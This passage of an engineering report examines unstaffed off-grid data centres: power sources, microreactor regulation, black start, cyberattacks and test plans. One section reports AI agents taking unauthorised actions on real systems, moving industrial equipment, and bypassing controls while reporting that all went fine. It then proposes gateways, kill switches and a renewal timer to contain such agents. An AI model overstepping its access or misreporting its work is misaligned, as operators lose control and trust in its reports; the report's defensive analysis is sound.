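| Starting and adjusting output | automatic, often under remote supervision | automatic | mostly automatic in planned designs, with a licensed person responsible |
| Regular work | filters, internal inspections | cleaning, failed inverters and motors | pumps, generators and sensors outside the reactor |
| Heavy work | exchanging and overhauling turbines | replacing batteries every 10 to 15 years | replacing the fuel or the whole reactor every few years |
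| If nobody comes | power runs short within weeks | output falls gradually | no operating record yet |

### Gas turbines and engines

Starting a gas turbine is already automatic. The controller first checks that the oil pressure and gas supply are normal and that no protective device is blocking the start. A starter motor turns the shaft for a few minutes to blow out any gas left from an earlier attempt. Then the igniters spark and the fuel valve opens. If the detectors sense no flame within about ten seconds, the valve closes and the sequence begins again.

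Once the fuel is burning steadily, the turbine speeds up under its own power. Its generator has to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the supply it is joining before its breaker can close. A 25 MW turbine derived from an aircraft engine can reach full output in about ten minutes, and a gas engine can in two to five minutes.

Remote operation is also well established. But the Hallett turbines, which operators control from Melbourne, run mainly when demand is high, while the illustrative site needs at least five turbines running all year. Gas pipeline compressor stations are a closer comparison. They run turbines of similar size, often for months at a time, under the control of a distant operations centre, though technicians still visit to maintain them. Volkswagen's plant can run for 72 hours without operators on site, which is only a fourteenth of the 42 days.

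Maintenance is harder to automate than control. The table gives typical intervals for a 25 MW aircraft-type turbine, though manufacturers shorten them for machines that start often or burn dirty fuel. The table assumes all seven turbines share the load and each runs about 8,300 hours a year.

| Work | Typical interval for one turbine | Jobs a year at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the compressor blades through fixed nozzles | 1 month | 84 |
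| Change the oil filters and sample the oil | 1 year | 7 |
| Replace the air filters | 18 months | 5 |
| Inspect the inside with a camera | 4,000 running hours | 15 |
| Replace the burners and the hottest blades | 25,000 running hours | 1 |
| Overhaul the whole turbine | 50,000 running hours | 1 |

The washing needs no manual work. The other planned jobs come to 29 a year, on top of the 29 or so repairs after failures. If an inspection stops a turbine for a day, an air filter change for half a day and each of the two heaviest jobs for three days, planned work takes up about 24 turbine-days a year. During that work, the site has only six other turbines. If the work went ahead regardless of what else had broken, it would add about 17 hours to the 33 hours a year when the site is short of power. Software could avoid nearly all of those extra hours by starting a job only when the other six turbines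 were running. The chance that two of those six would fail during a one-day job is about 1 in 500.

To inspect the inside of a turbine, a technician waits for it to cool, unscrews small plugs in the casing and threads in a camera on a flexible cable. Someone turns the shaft slowly so that every blade passes the camera. Software could examine the pictures, but a robot would have to remove the plugs, guide the cable past the blades and leave nothing behind, because a loose screw could destroy the turbine when it next starts.

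Overhauls may be easier to automate than they sound. Aircraft-type turbines are light for their power, and crews commonly slide out the whole core, fit a spare and send the old one to a workshop. This takes two or three days, much of it spent disconnecting fuel, oil and sensor lines. Connectors that join automatically would make the job more like replacing a server. It would still need a crane, because the core weighs several tonnes, and the workshop would still depend on people.

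Hot weather could also force the site to run a spare turbine. A turbine rated at 25 MW on a 15°C day can lose 15% of its output at 35°C, because warm air is less dense. Five turbines would then produce only 106 MW, so the site would need a sixth when its demand for cooling was highest. Operators often chill the incoming air to recover some of the loss, but this adds another machine to maintain.

Piston engines lose less output in the heat, and a single failure removes less power, but they need more frequent maintenance. The site would need 30 engines of 4.25 MW to carry its load. If each had 20 cylinders and needed new spark plugs every 4,000 hours and an oil change every 2,000, the site would need about 1,300 spark plugs and 130 oil changes a year. Fixed pipes and pumps can change the oil without anyone present. A robot could probably change the plugs, since the job is the same every time,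 but at 95% reliability it would get about 65 wrong each year.

### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels burn no fuel and have few moving parts, so they need urgent attention much less often. The difficulty is supplying a constant load through the night and the winter. At 125 MW, the illustrative site uses 3,000 MWh a day. In a sunny desert, 1 MW of sun-tracking panels might average 6 MWh a day over the year but only 4 MWh a day in midwinter, including cloudy days.

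In midwinter the batteries would carry the site for about 14 hours a night, supplying 1,750 MWh. Batteries lose about a tenth of the energy that passes through them, so the panels would have to deliver 1,940 MWh to charge them, plus 1,250 MWh used directly during the day:

array size = (1,940 + 1,250) ÷ 4 ≈ 800 MW

That is more than six times the site's load and would take about 1.3 million panels on perhaps 16 square kilometres. Running the site through three days with almost no sun would take about 9,000 MWh of batteries. These would cost $1.35 billion at an assumed $150 per kWh, about as much as the chips at the low end of their price range. Halving the load on dark days would halve the battery capacity needed.

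Such a farm would need many small repairs. Suppose it had 15,000 motors to turn the panels, 200 large inverters to convert the panels' output to alternating current, and 1,800 battery containers. If 1% of the motors and 10% of the inverters and containers failed each year, the farm would need about 350 repairs a year, six times as many as the gas turbines would need.

But each repair could wait much longer. A failed inverter removes 0.5% of the farm's output, whereas a failed turbine removes a seventh of the gas plant's capacity. With 20% more panel and battery capacity than it needed, the farm could probably go about 18 months without repair before it fell short in midwinter. Even then, the site would lose only a little computing at a time. The failure rates behind this estimate are assumptions, but the true rates would have to be more than ten times higher to shorten the interval to the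 gas plant's 42 days.

Dust is more urgent. If it cut output by 0.3% a day, two months without rain or cleaning would reduce output by 16%. Since the 2010s, desert solar farms have used robots that travel along the rows at night and brush off the dust, some without water. Many of these robots clean only one row, so an 800 MW farm could need thousands, and their brushes and batteries wear out.

Robots have also begun to install panels. The American power company AES introduced one in 2024 that lifts panels into place, while people do other work such as connecting cables. A robot that placed one panel a minute around the clock would take two and a half years to fill the illustrative farm, so ten could do it in three months. At an unattended site, such robots would mainly replace panels after a hailstorm, since the owner could leave isolated broken ones where they are.

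Combining solar with gas might suit an unattended site better than either alone. If the turbines ran only a tenth of the time, always started and never failed while idle, the average time before a shortage would rise from 42 days to about 14 months. If they started 40 times a year and one start in a hundred caused a failure that needed repair, the average would fall to about seven months. The generators could still be repaired on the same twice-yearly visits as the pumps.

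### How a small reactor shuts down and cools itself

A nuclear reactor could run for years on one load of fuel, through night and winter. Neutrons split uranium atoms in the fuel, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. A reactor is "critical" when each round of splitting causes another of the same size, so its power stays constant.

In many designs, overheating slows the reaction by itself. Hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and the fuel and surrounding materials expand, which lets more neutrons escape. Suppose each extra degree removes 0.005% of the neutrons needed for the next round. If a faulty control creates a surplus of 0.5%, a temperature rise of 100°C cancels it. Control rods that drop or spring into place when they lose power then keep the reaction stopped as the fuel cools.

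Stopping the reaction doesn't stop all the heat, because the remains of split atoms continue to decay. A standard approximation for this decay heat is

P ÷ P₀ = 0.0622 × (t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

where P₀ is the heat output before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of running, the decay heat is about 3.7% of full power ten seconds after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day.

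Small reactors are much easier to cool after shutdown than large ones. A reactor that generates 1 MW of electricity produces about 3 MW of heat while running, but an hour after shutdown it has to shed only 30 kW, less than a third of what one of the site's racks gives off. That heat can pass through the reactor's walls into the air rising past them, without a pump. An hour after shutdown, a conventional 1,000 MW reactor still has to shed about 30 MW, and it has much less surface area per unit of heat.

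The blogger genathekernel, in *NRC Part 57*, cautions that such passive safety doesn't prevent fuel damage under every imaginable condition, though it can make the consequences much smaller. Passive safety also protects the public but doesn't keep the power on. A reactor that shuts itself down safely still leaves the data centre without its output, and its generator and pumps can fail like any others.

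### What US rules ask of an unattended reactor

US nuclear law requires a licence for anyone who operates a reactor's controls, which could make very small reactors uneconomic. The illustrative site would need 125 reactors of 1 MW. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock for each reactor would take about 625 people, compared with five if one operator at a time covered all of them.

Two new sets of rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could make the smaller number possible. One of them, Part 53, covers advanced reactors of any size and took effect on 29 April 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes a new category under Part 53, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", whose design needs no human action to prevent or limit an accident.

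Such plants can use generally licensed reactor operators. One general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, whereas at other plants the NRC examines and licenses each operator individually. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* adds that owners get more freedom to decide how many staff they need and where those staff work. Part 53 therefore allows a smaller staff but still requires a responsible person.

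Part 57, which the NRC proposed in spring 2026, goes further for small, simple reactors. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor qualifies only if an accident would not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, about three years' worth of natural background, and if it holds at most 10 tonnes of fuel. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026) that the rule is meant for reactors of up to 100 MW.

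The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposal *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would allow both remote and autonomous operation. The NRC calls this "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC" and asks the public whether to allow it and what extra requirements it would need. Much of what the NRC would require of an unattended reactor is therefore still undecided.

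The draft would already require the owner to have an NRC-approved staffing plan and to get a licence amendment to change it. A licensed person would need the means to assess the plant's condition in an emergency and "immediately initiate a manual reactor shutdown". When the reactor is shut down for refuelling, a licensed person would have to supervise the work. NRC inspectors would have "unfettered access" throughout the plant's life.

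Owners of "facilities without personnel on site" whose reactors use fuel enriched beyond the usual level would also have to take a physical inventory of the fuel at least every six months, instead of every twelve, to check that none was missing. Unless the NRC accepted a remote check, someone would have to visit about as often as crews visit the Oseberg H platform.

The draft would let operators keep their licences even if "very long periods may elapse" between occasions when they need to use the controls. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors. An AI system that adjusted output within approved limits would probably count as an automatic control system, but it couldn't replace that operator. Licensed operators would also have authority to depart from the licence's conditions in an emergency, because the NRC says it can't predict every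 situation a plant might face.

For an off-grid site, the most useful change may be permission for "load following", in which a reactor automatically adjusts its output on outside instructions as demand changes. Existing rules do not allow this. Part 57 would, if automatic controls, protective features or a licensed person's continuous oversight kept the reactor safe. Without load following, the batteries would have to absorb every change in the chips' demand.

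The proposal may not achieve its aims. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that its success depends largely on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation, and that these assumptions could create new disputes about which reactors qualify. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) points out that every reactor would still need its own licensing decision, even when the designs are nearly identical.

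Part 57 does not yet seem to be law. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule, but the NRC does not appear to have published it by 24 November. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulation finalised under that order, which implies that Part 57 was still a proposal when the NRC finalised that rule.

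### No commercial microreactor generates power yet

Microreactors (very small reactors, usually built in a factory) made rapid progress in 2026, but none is in commercial operation. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs that went critical in the United States by 22 November. A reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat, and all seven runs were physics tests, not sustained power generation. One of the seven reactors, a one-fifth-scale version of Westinghouse's eVinci, went critical a second time at 663°C.

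Longer tests are due soon. Antares, the first private developer to go critical, has dismantled its first reactor and plans to run the next at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos was in its final safety review in November, before a test equivalent to 60 days at full power. Last Energy's pilot, which uses the full-size core of its planned 20 MW reactor, was at the same stage.

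Even perfect results would leave much uncertain about reliability. If Kaleidos ran for 60 days without an unplanned shutdown, we could be 95% confident only that it averages less than one every 20 days. At one every 20 days, 125 Kaleidos reactors would have about six unplanned shutdowns a day between them. Six months without one at Antares would lengthen the 20-day limit to about 60 days for its reactor.

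The Department of Energy authorises these tests, but a commercial plant would need the NRC's approval. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in late November Radiant was still waiting for a licence to receive fuel at its planned factory, and that later steps, such as fuelling reactors there, would need separate licences. Microreactor developers already have a customer in the US Army, which in August awarded up to $2.2 billion for five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov.

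### Keeping an isolated site in balance

Whatever the source, a site with no grid connection has to match supply to demand from one moment to the next. The frequency of its alternating current, 60 Hz in the United States, shows whether it is succeeding. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the shortfall, f is the frequency and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds that the energy stored in their rotation could supply full power. For turbines of this type, H might be about 2.

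If all seven turbines share the load and one fails, the site loses 18 MW and the frequency starts to fall at about 1.8 Hz a second. Protective devices might begin to disconnect equipment after a drop of 3 Hz, less than two seconds later. The other six turbines have enough capacity to make up the loss but need a moment to respond, so a battery has to supply the missing power within a fraction of a second. On a national grid, a loss of 18 MW would be too small to notice.

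The opposite problem occurs when a training job stops. If half of the computing switched off at once, the frequency would rise by more than 4 Hz a second until the battery absorbed the surplus. The battery's controller is therefore another possible common cause of failure. A safer design would use several smaller batteries with separate controllers, any of which could hold the frequency long enough for software to reduce the load.

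### From blackout to full load

Eventually, something will stop all seven turbines. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, this would happen about once every two and a half years. The site then needs a black start, which means restarting a power plant with no outside electricity.

Suppose the pressure in the gas pipeline drops for ten minutes. The site's UPS batteries can run the computers and coolant pumps at full load for five minutes. A larger battery beside the generators can supply 60 MW and holds 60 MWh. Separate batteries power the protection systems, the breakers and the second network for eight hours. The timings below are estimates for a restart in which everything works.

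| Minute | What happens | Where a person now steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all seven turbines shut down, UPS batteries take over | operators receive the alarms |
| 0–1 | software saves running jobs and slows the chips | operators decide what to shut down |
| 1–4 | servers switch off, the main breakers open | operators check that every breaker has opened |
| 4–6 | software works out what failed first | an engineer confirms the cause, and technicians inspect the switchgear and reset devices by hand |
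| 6–8 | the large battery powers the turbines' pumps, fans and controls | an operator authorises the first breaker to close |
| 8–15 | starter motors turn all seven turbines slowly | technicians check the oil and gas lines |
| 15–25 | the first turbine starts and joins the battery's supply | a technician looks for leaks and unusual noise |
| 25–40 | cooling restarts, more turbines start | technicians restart chillers that have locked themselves out |
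| 40–90 | the remaining turbines start, and computers return in blocks of 5 MW | technicians repair servers that won't restart |

With every turbine gone, the frequency would drop by more than 10 Hz a second. The large battery could prevent the blackout only if the site shed 65 MW within about a third of a second, before the overloaded battery disconnected to protect itself. Fast electronic switches could shed the load in time, but in this example they fail.

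The UPS batteries then have to last until the servers shut down safely. If the chips run at full power for one minute and at a fifth of full power for three more, they use about 2.7 MWh, roughly a third of what the batteries hold. The rest can run the coolant pumps and provide a reserve in case the restart fails.

If the cooling towers stop and the chips are slowed, the water in the cooling loop warms by only about 2.3°C in the first four minutes, which is harmless. But if the coolant pumps also stop, the chips could overheat within about a minute, so the pumps must share the computers' UPS protection.

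The most awkward deadline is for some aircraft-type turbines, which have to start turning again within about ten minutes of an emergency stop at high power. Otherwise parts inside cool unevenly and may rub, and the operator has to wait about four hours before trying to restart. Turning seven turbines might take 1 to 2 MW, which the large battery can easily supply. Automation has a clear advantage here, because a person who needed fifteen minutes to reach the control room would miss the deadline.

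Finding the cause of a shutdown is the hardest step to do without people. If a short circuit stopped the turbines, restoring power could start a fire. Many plants therefore have a lockout relay, which keeps breakers open until somebody resets it by hand, usually after an inspection. A motor could reset the relay, but the software would first need good evidence that the circuit was safe.

The battery can provide some of that evidence. Its electronics can raise the voltage slowly from zero while limiting the current. If the current climbs sharply at a low voltage, there is probably a short circuit, and the battery can stop before much damage occurs. This low-voltage check would miss insulation that fails only at full voltage. Raising the voltage slowly also avoids the large surge that a transformer draws when it suddenly receives full voltage.

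Each item has to restart after the equipment it depends on. The turbines' oil pumps and controls come first, along with a gas compressor if the pipeline pressure is too low for the turbines. Cooling has to run before the chips do. The first computers have to be switched on in small steps. With one turbine running and no battery, switching on 5 MW of load would make the frequency fall by about 3 Hz a second, compared with about 0.4 Hz a second with all seven turbines running.

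Some equipment will not restart after a shutdown, because switching off thousands of machines at once exposes faults that went unnoticed while they ran, such as a weak power supply. If one server in a hundred failed to restart, the site would have about 60 to repair. The other servers wouldn't be delayed, but the repair robots would face several days' normal work at once. Chillers are more important. In Phoenix, technicians needed most of a day to get several running again, one at a time.

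Whether an automatic restart succeeds depends on the steps that have no backup. If each turbine starts 95% of the time, at least five of the seven will start 99.6% of the time. But suppose the restart also has 30 other steps that must all work. If each is 99% reliable, the whole sequence succeeds only 74% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 97% of the time. Duplicate batteries, breakers and controllers would help most at the beginning, when one fault can stop everything that follows.

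A long gas outage could also drain the large battery before the turbines can restart. If the turbines' controls, pumps and slow turning take 3 MW, the battery lasts 20 hours. In a longer outage, software would have to switch off more equipment and keep a few megawatt-hours for the restart. The battery might be nearly empty when a blackout starts if it has just covered for a broken turbine, so software should never let normal running use the restart reserve.

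At an ordinary site, the grid could supply the power needed to restart, and operators could take as long as they needed to investigate. At an isolated site, people have to bring a mobile generator if the battery is empty. Solar panels can recharge the batteries each morning, provided that the controls keep enough power to start up. A microreactor can't necessarily do the same, because its pumps and controls may need electricity before it can restart.

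Even a small grid connection would remove much of this risk. A 5 MW line could power the turbines' equipment through a long gas outage, or recharge the empty 60 MWh battery in about 12 hours. It would be far too small to run the computers, but a developer might get it years sooner than a connection for the full 125 MW.

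## Keeping the site secure and under human authority

During a black start, people check breakers, confirm causes and authorise the first connection. Even on an ordinary day, staff provide more than labour.

| What staff do | What could replace it | What the site loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice intruders | cameras, door sensors, patrol robots | somebody near enough to respond within minutes |
| Question a bad command | fixed limits, a second program that must agree | suspicion of commands that are allowed but make no sense |
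| Take over from automatic controls | remote operators, simple fallback rules | familiarity with the machines, hands that work without a network |
| Cut the power by hand | a separately wired stop switch | somebody on the spot who can see that the power is off |

Intruders are easier to spot at an empty site, because anyone there without an appointment is suspect, but they are harder to stop. Suppose the fence and doors delay an intruder for ten minutes. Guards on site could arrive in three minutes, but police from the nearest town might need 25, which would be too late to prevent damage even if the cameras detected the intruder immediately. The owner could add barriers that take another 15 minutes to get through, but these would also slow down firefighters and repair crews. Facebook's physical security delayed its engineers in this way during an outage in 2021.

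A technician ordered to open the wrong breaker may question the order. A second program of a different design could provide a similar safeguard by checking every command that can't be undone. If each program makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 commands, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one command in a million. If a tenth of each program's mistakes have a shared cause, such as an outdated circuit diagram, both will be wrong on about one command in 10,000.

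Rules also work partly because people adapt them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few procedures or automatic systems would work without it.

### Why remote operators struggle to take over

Many owners would keep a remote operator to take over when the automatic controls fail. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such a job is close to impossible. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they couldn't automate. The operator gets little practice but needs more skill than usual when something goes wrong.

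Watching a screen doesn't keep the operator ready. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump speeds up to make up for a worsening blockage, the flow looks normal until the pump reaches its top speed.

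Bainbridge also notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The illustrative site can't wait that long after a blackout, because it has only minutes to save its computing jobs and get its turbines turning. For failures that unfold in seconds, Bainbridge concludes that the automatic response has to be reliable, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

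Suppose one operator at a time oversees 20 such sites, which takes five people working in shifts, and each site needs an operator to take over once a year. Each operator would take over four times a year, but only once in five years at any particular site. Better automation would make this practice even rarer, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest spending on operator training.

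Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. The illustrative site could allow this fairly safely when all seven generators are working, since an operator could run one by hand while the other six carried the load.

Twenty sites would rarely need the operator at the same time if they failed independently. If each takeover lasted four hours, the chance that another site would need help in that time would be just under 1%. But a faulty software update or a cyberattack could affect all 20 at once.

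### The cyberattack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers targeted the substations connecting at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. Such substations are typically unstaffed. The attackers damaged the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command each substation, so the operator lost remote control. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska judged that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

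The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by changing passwords and network addresses and corrupting built-in software. Once a device stops responding over the network, somebody has to visit it or reach it by a separate connection. Dragos, a security company that helped investigate, said the attackers disabled some key equipment beyond repair (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). A site without people would therefore need spare controllers and a robot that can fit them.

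In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on a staffed plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At around 7 a.m. the attackers stopped the plant's steam turbine and water treatment, and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting the controllers. Staff restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat or electricity.

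Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. Staff initially assumed that maintenance contractors had made a mistake. Repair software could make the same error and restore the controllers while the attackers could still stop them again. When several controllers stop without a physical cause, the software should disconnect the site from outside networks before restoring them. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* lists an isolation plan among the recommendations in recent government guidance on connecting industrial systems.

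The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. The operator had rules for communicating with the substation controllers, but none for securing the management settings of the mobile routers. CERT Polska advises plant owners not to trust a private network they don't control any more than they trust the internet. The illustrative site should treat any outside connection to its second network the same way.

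Security software at a larger heat and power plant automatically detected and blocked a program designed to destroy data. The UK and the EU attributed the campaign to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points out that attackers can repeat an attack across sites with identical settings. An owner with 20 identical unstaffed sites would save on spare parts and training, but would be more exposed to such an attack.

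### AI agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent with access to plant controls could also cause trouble without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach limits on its task or on human oversight. Its examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

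In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that investigators found no resulting harm. It also cautions that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result does not show how often products in use would do this.

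TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half affected an outside organisation. It names an Australian government health portal among the victims, but no power plant.

AI models can also operate unfamiliar industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test in an isolated laboratory in which models reached the controls and moved physical machinery. The consultancy Booz Allen had set them these objectives, so the test does not show what models would do uninstructed.

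These cases make it unwise to give an agent a general login to the plant and rely on instructions to limit its use. The site also needs sensors and records that the agent can't alter, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says that agents sometimes bypass a control and then report that everything went fine.

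Government advice is stricter still. In May 2026, cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on AI agents. It advises organisations never to give agents broad access to critical systems and to use them only for low-risk tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

An owner who followed this advice could let an agent diagnose faults and recommend repairs, but not let it run the power plant. Ordinary control rules could still run the plant in normal conditions. However, an agent would be most useful for unfamiliar faults, and those are the hardest to fix when its access is narrow.

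### Limits the agent cannot change

A gateway between the agent and the plant can keep the agent's access narrow. The gateway is a simple program on its own computer that accepts only a short list of commands, each within a fixed range. It might let the agent stop a generator for maintenance only if at least five others would keep running. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening too far, and an interlock can prevent a breaker from closing onto an earthed circuit, whatever commands any software sends.

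Limits on single commands may not prevent harmful sequences. Starting a turbine is normal, but starting it ten times a day would wear it out early. The gateway also has to limit how often the agent can repeat a command.

The protection system should accept no commands from the agent. In two cases in Poland, attackers used the network to disable protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. A one-way link would let such devices send readings out but receive nothing. However, changing their settings would then require a visit.

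People also need a way to stop the site without relying on the agent or its network. A breaker can be built to stay closed only while it receives a steady signal on a separate wire, so that cutting the wire opens it. Operators could interrupt the signal remotely, and firefighters could do so with a switch at the gate. At the South Korean data centre that caught fire in 2025, the burning room had power for nearly three hours.

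An agent that controls the repair robots could use them to reach any switch a person could, and close the breaker again. The shutdown switch therefore needs an enclosure that the robots can't open, and it has to stop the robots too. A person would have to maintain the switch, so the owner would deliberately keep that job for a human.

The owner must also decide how many people must agree to stop the site remotely. Suppose three people have the authority, and each is independently reachable 90% of the time. At least one can be reached 99.9% of the time, but at least two can be reached only 97.2% of the time. Requiring two would prevent someone with a single stolen password from shutting down the site. But nearly 3% of the time, too few people would be reachable to stop it remotely, and someone would have to use the switch at the gate.

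### When the link to people fails

The case for stopping when the site loses contact with its operators is that nobody can correct a mistake, and the lost connection may be the first sign of an attack. The US practices recommend policies for shutting down agents when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

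The case for continuing is that stopping is risky too, and that a rule to stop immediately would let anyone who could cut the cables shut down the site. A site that lost contact four times a year and took 90 minutes to restart each time would lose six hours a year even if every restart worked. If each restart had 30 critical steps and each step were 99% reliable, about one restart a year would fail. Poland's wind and solar farms kept supplying electricity through snowstorms because they did not stop when they lost contact.

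Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap, which it isn't at an off-grid site. A better rule there would take away the agent's authority to give commands as soon as contact fails, but keep power and cooling running under the ordinary rules. The robots would park safely. If contact had not returned after three days, the site would save its work and shut down with full batteries.

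The robots could be parked for three days with little risk. If all seven generators were working at the start, the chance of running short of power in that time would be about 1 in 700.

A separate timer could enforce the three-day limit, and people would renew the site's permission to run for as long as they had contact with it. The site would stop three days after the last renewal, which would deliberately prevent it from becoming part of a self-sufficient AI system. An owner who wanted the site to run alone for months would have to weaken or remove this safeguard.

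### Insurance, standards and law

We found no law or technical standard written specifically for unstaffed data centres, and no published insurance terms for them. TechTarget says that insurers are unlikely to be comfortable with such sites and that most liability insurers still want people working in data centres, but it cites no policy or survey. Its concerns include automatic shutdowns with nobody present to confirm the decision.

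Existing rules cover parts of the problem. IEC 61508 applies to protection functions whether or not anyone is on site, and the draft US rules for microreactors would still require a licensed person. The US practices on control incidents are voluntary and mainly concern training and testing AI. Dragos notes that many energy sites are too small for regulations to apply. Some rules written for the grid might also not apply to an off-grid plant.

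The owner of a site is still responsible for it after removing the staff. Evgeny Zaretskov, the security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent". His reasoning, which is an opinion and not a court ruling, is that the company chose the system and decided how much authority to give it.

A rough calculation suggests why insurers might hesitate. If each of the illustrative site's 65 to 130 workers costs $100,000 a year, removing them all saves $6.5 million to $13 million a year, before paying for robots. The chips alone are worth $1.25 billion to $2 billion. The saving would disappear if having no staff raised the yearly chance of losing all the chips by 0.3 to 1 percentage points.

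Insurers would need a long record to rule out an increase that small. If 100 unstaffed sites ran for three years without such a loss, insurers could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 1% a year. Showing that it was below 0.3% would take about 1,000 site-years without such a loss.

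## Testing whether a site can run unattended

Before the staff leave, a site's owner and insurer would want evidence that the site can run without them. An acceptance test with rules fixed in advance could provide it.

### What counts as a pass

The owner first has to define the load and the period for the test. For the illustrative site, the rule might be that at least 49,000 of the 50,000 chips are available 99% of the time over a year, which allows about 88 hours below that number. The chips also have to be busy, because some faults don't show under a light load. The test has to include a summer and a winter, since turbines lose output in the heat and cooling towers can freeze.

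The test also needs a physical boundary. Lorries may deliver parts to a loading dock and gas may arrive by pipeline, but people do no work inside the fence. The owner records deliveries separately.

Interventions include remote help as well as physical work, and counting them requires judging what would otherwise have happened. An operator who restarts a pump over the network can't be sure whether the software would have restarted it a minute later. The simplest solution is to count every human action on the equipment, have an outside reviewer remove those that made no difference, and publish both totals. Approving a repair counts if the software would have waited for the approval. A software update that corrects a fault found during the test also counts, but choosing which AI model to train next does not.

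### Sending the staff home in stages

At first the software proposes actions, the staff do what they think best, and engineers compare the two. Google and Yokogawa both started this way before giving their programs direct control. But the comparison can leave out some of the staff's work. For example, a technician who tightens a loose joint on the morning round removes a fault that the software would have had to find. Staff therefore have to record everything they fix, including things nobody asked them to.

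Next, the software acts while staff watch. Staff then leave for a day, a week, a month and finally a year. They remain on call, and if they intervene, the stage ends and restarts once engineers have fixed the cause. The table shows how much work each stage would involve at the failure rates used so far. Its last column gives the chance that the site would keep full power throughout the stage if nothing on site could repair a generator.

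| Stage | Interruptions to computing jobs | Interruptions that now need a person | Generator failures | Pump and electrical jobs | Chance of full power with no generator repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 24 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| Week | 170 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 99% |
| Month | 730 | 5 | 2.4 | 26 | 64% |
| Year | 8,900 | 64 | 29 | 315 | practically none |

A site that can't repair its generators would therefore keep full power through a month-long test almost two times in three, just by using up its spares. The test would have to last about 90 days for that chance to fall to 5%. A quicker test is to start the month with two generators deliberately out of order. A site that couldn't repair them would have a 17% chance of keeping full power for 30 days.

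### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each trial of a repair fails with probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, engineers usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

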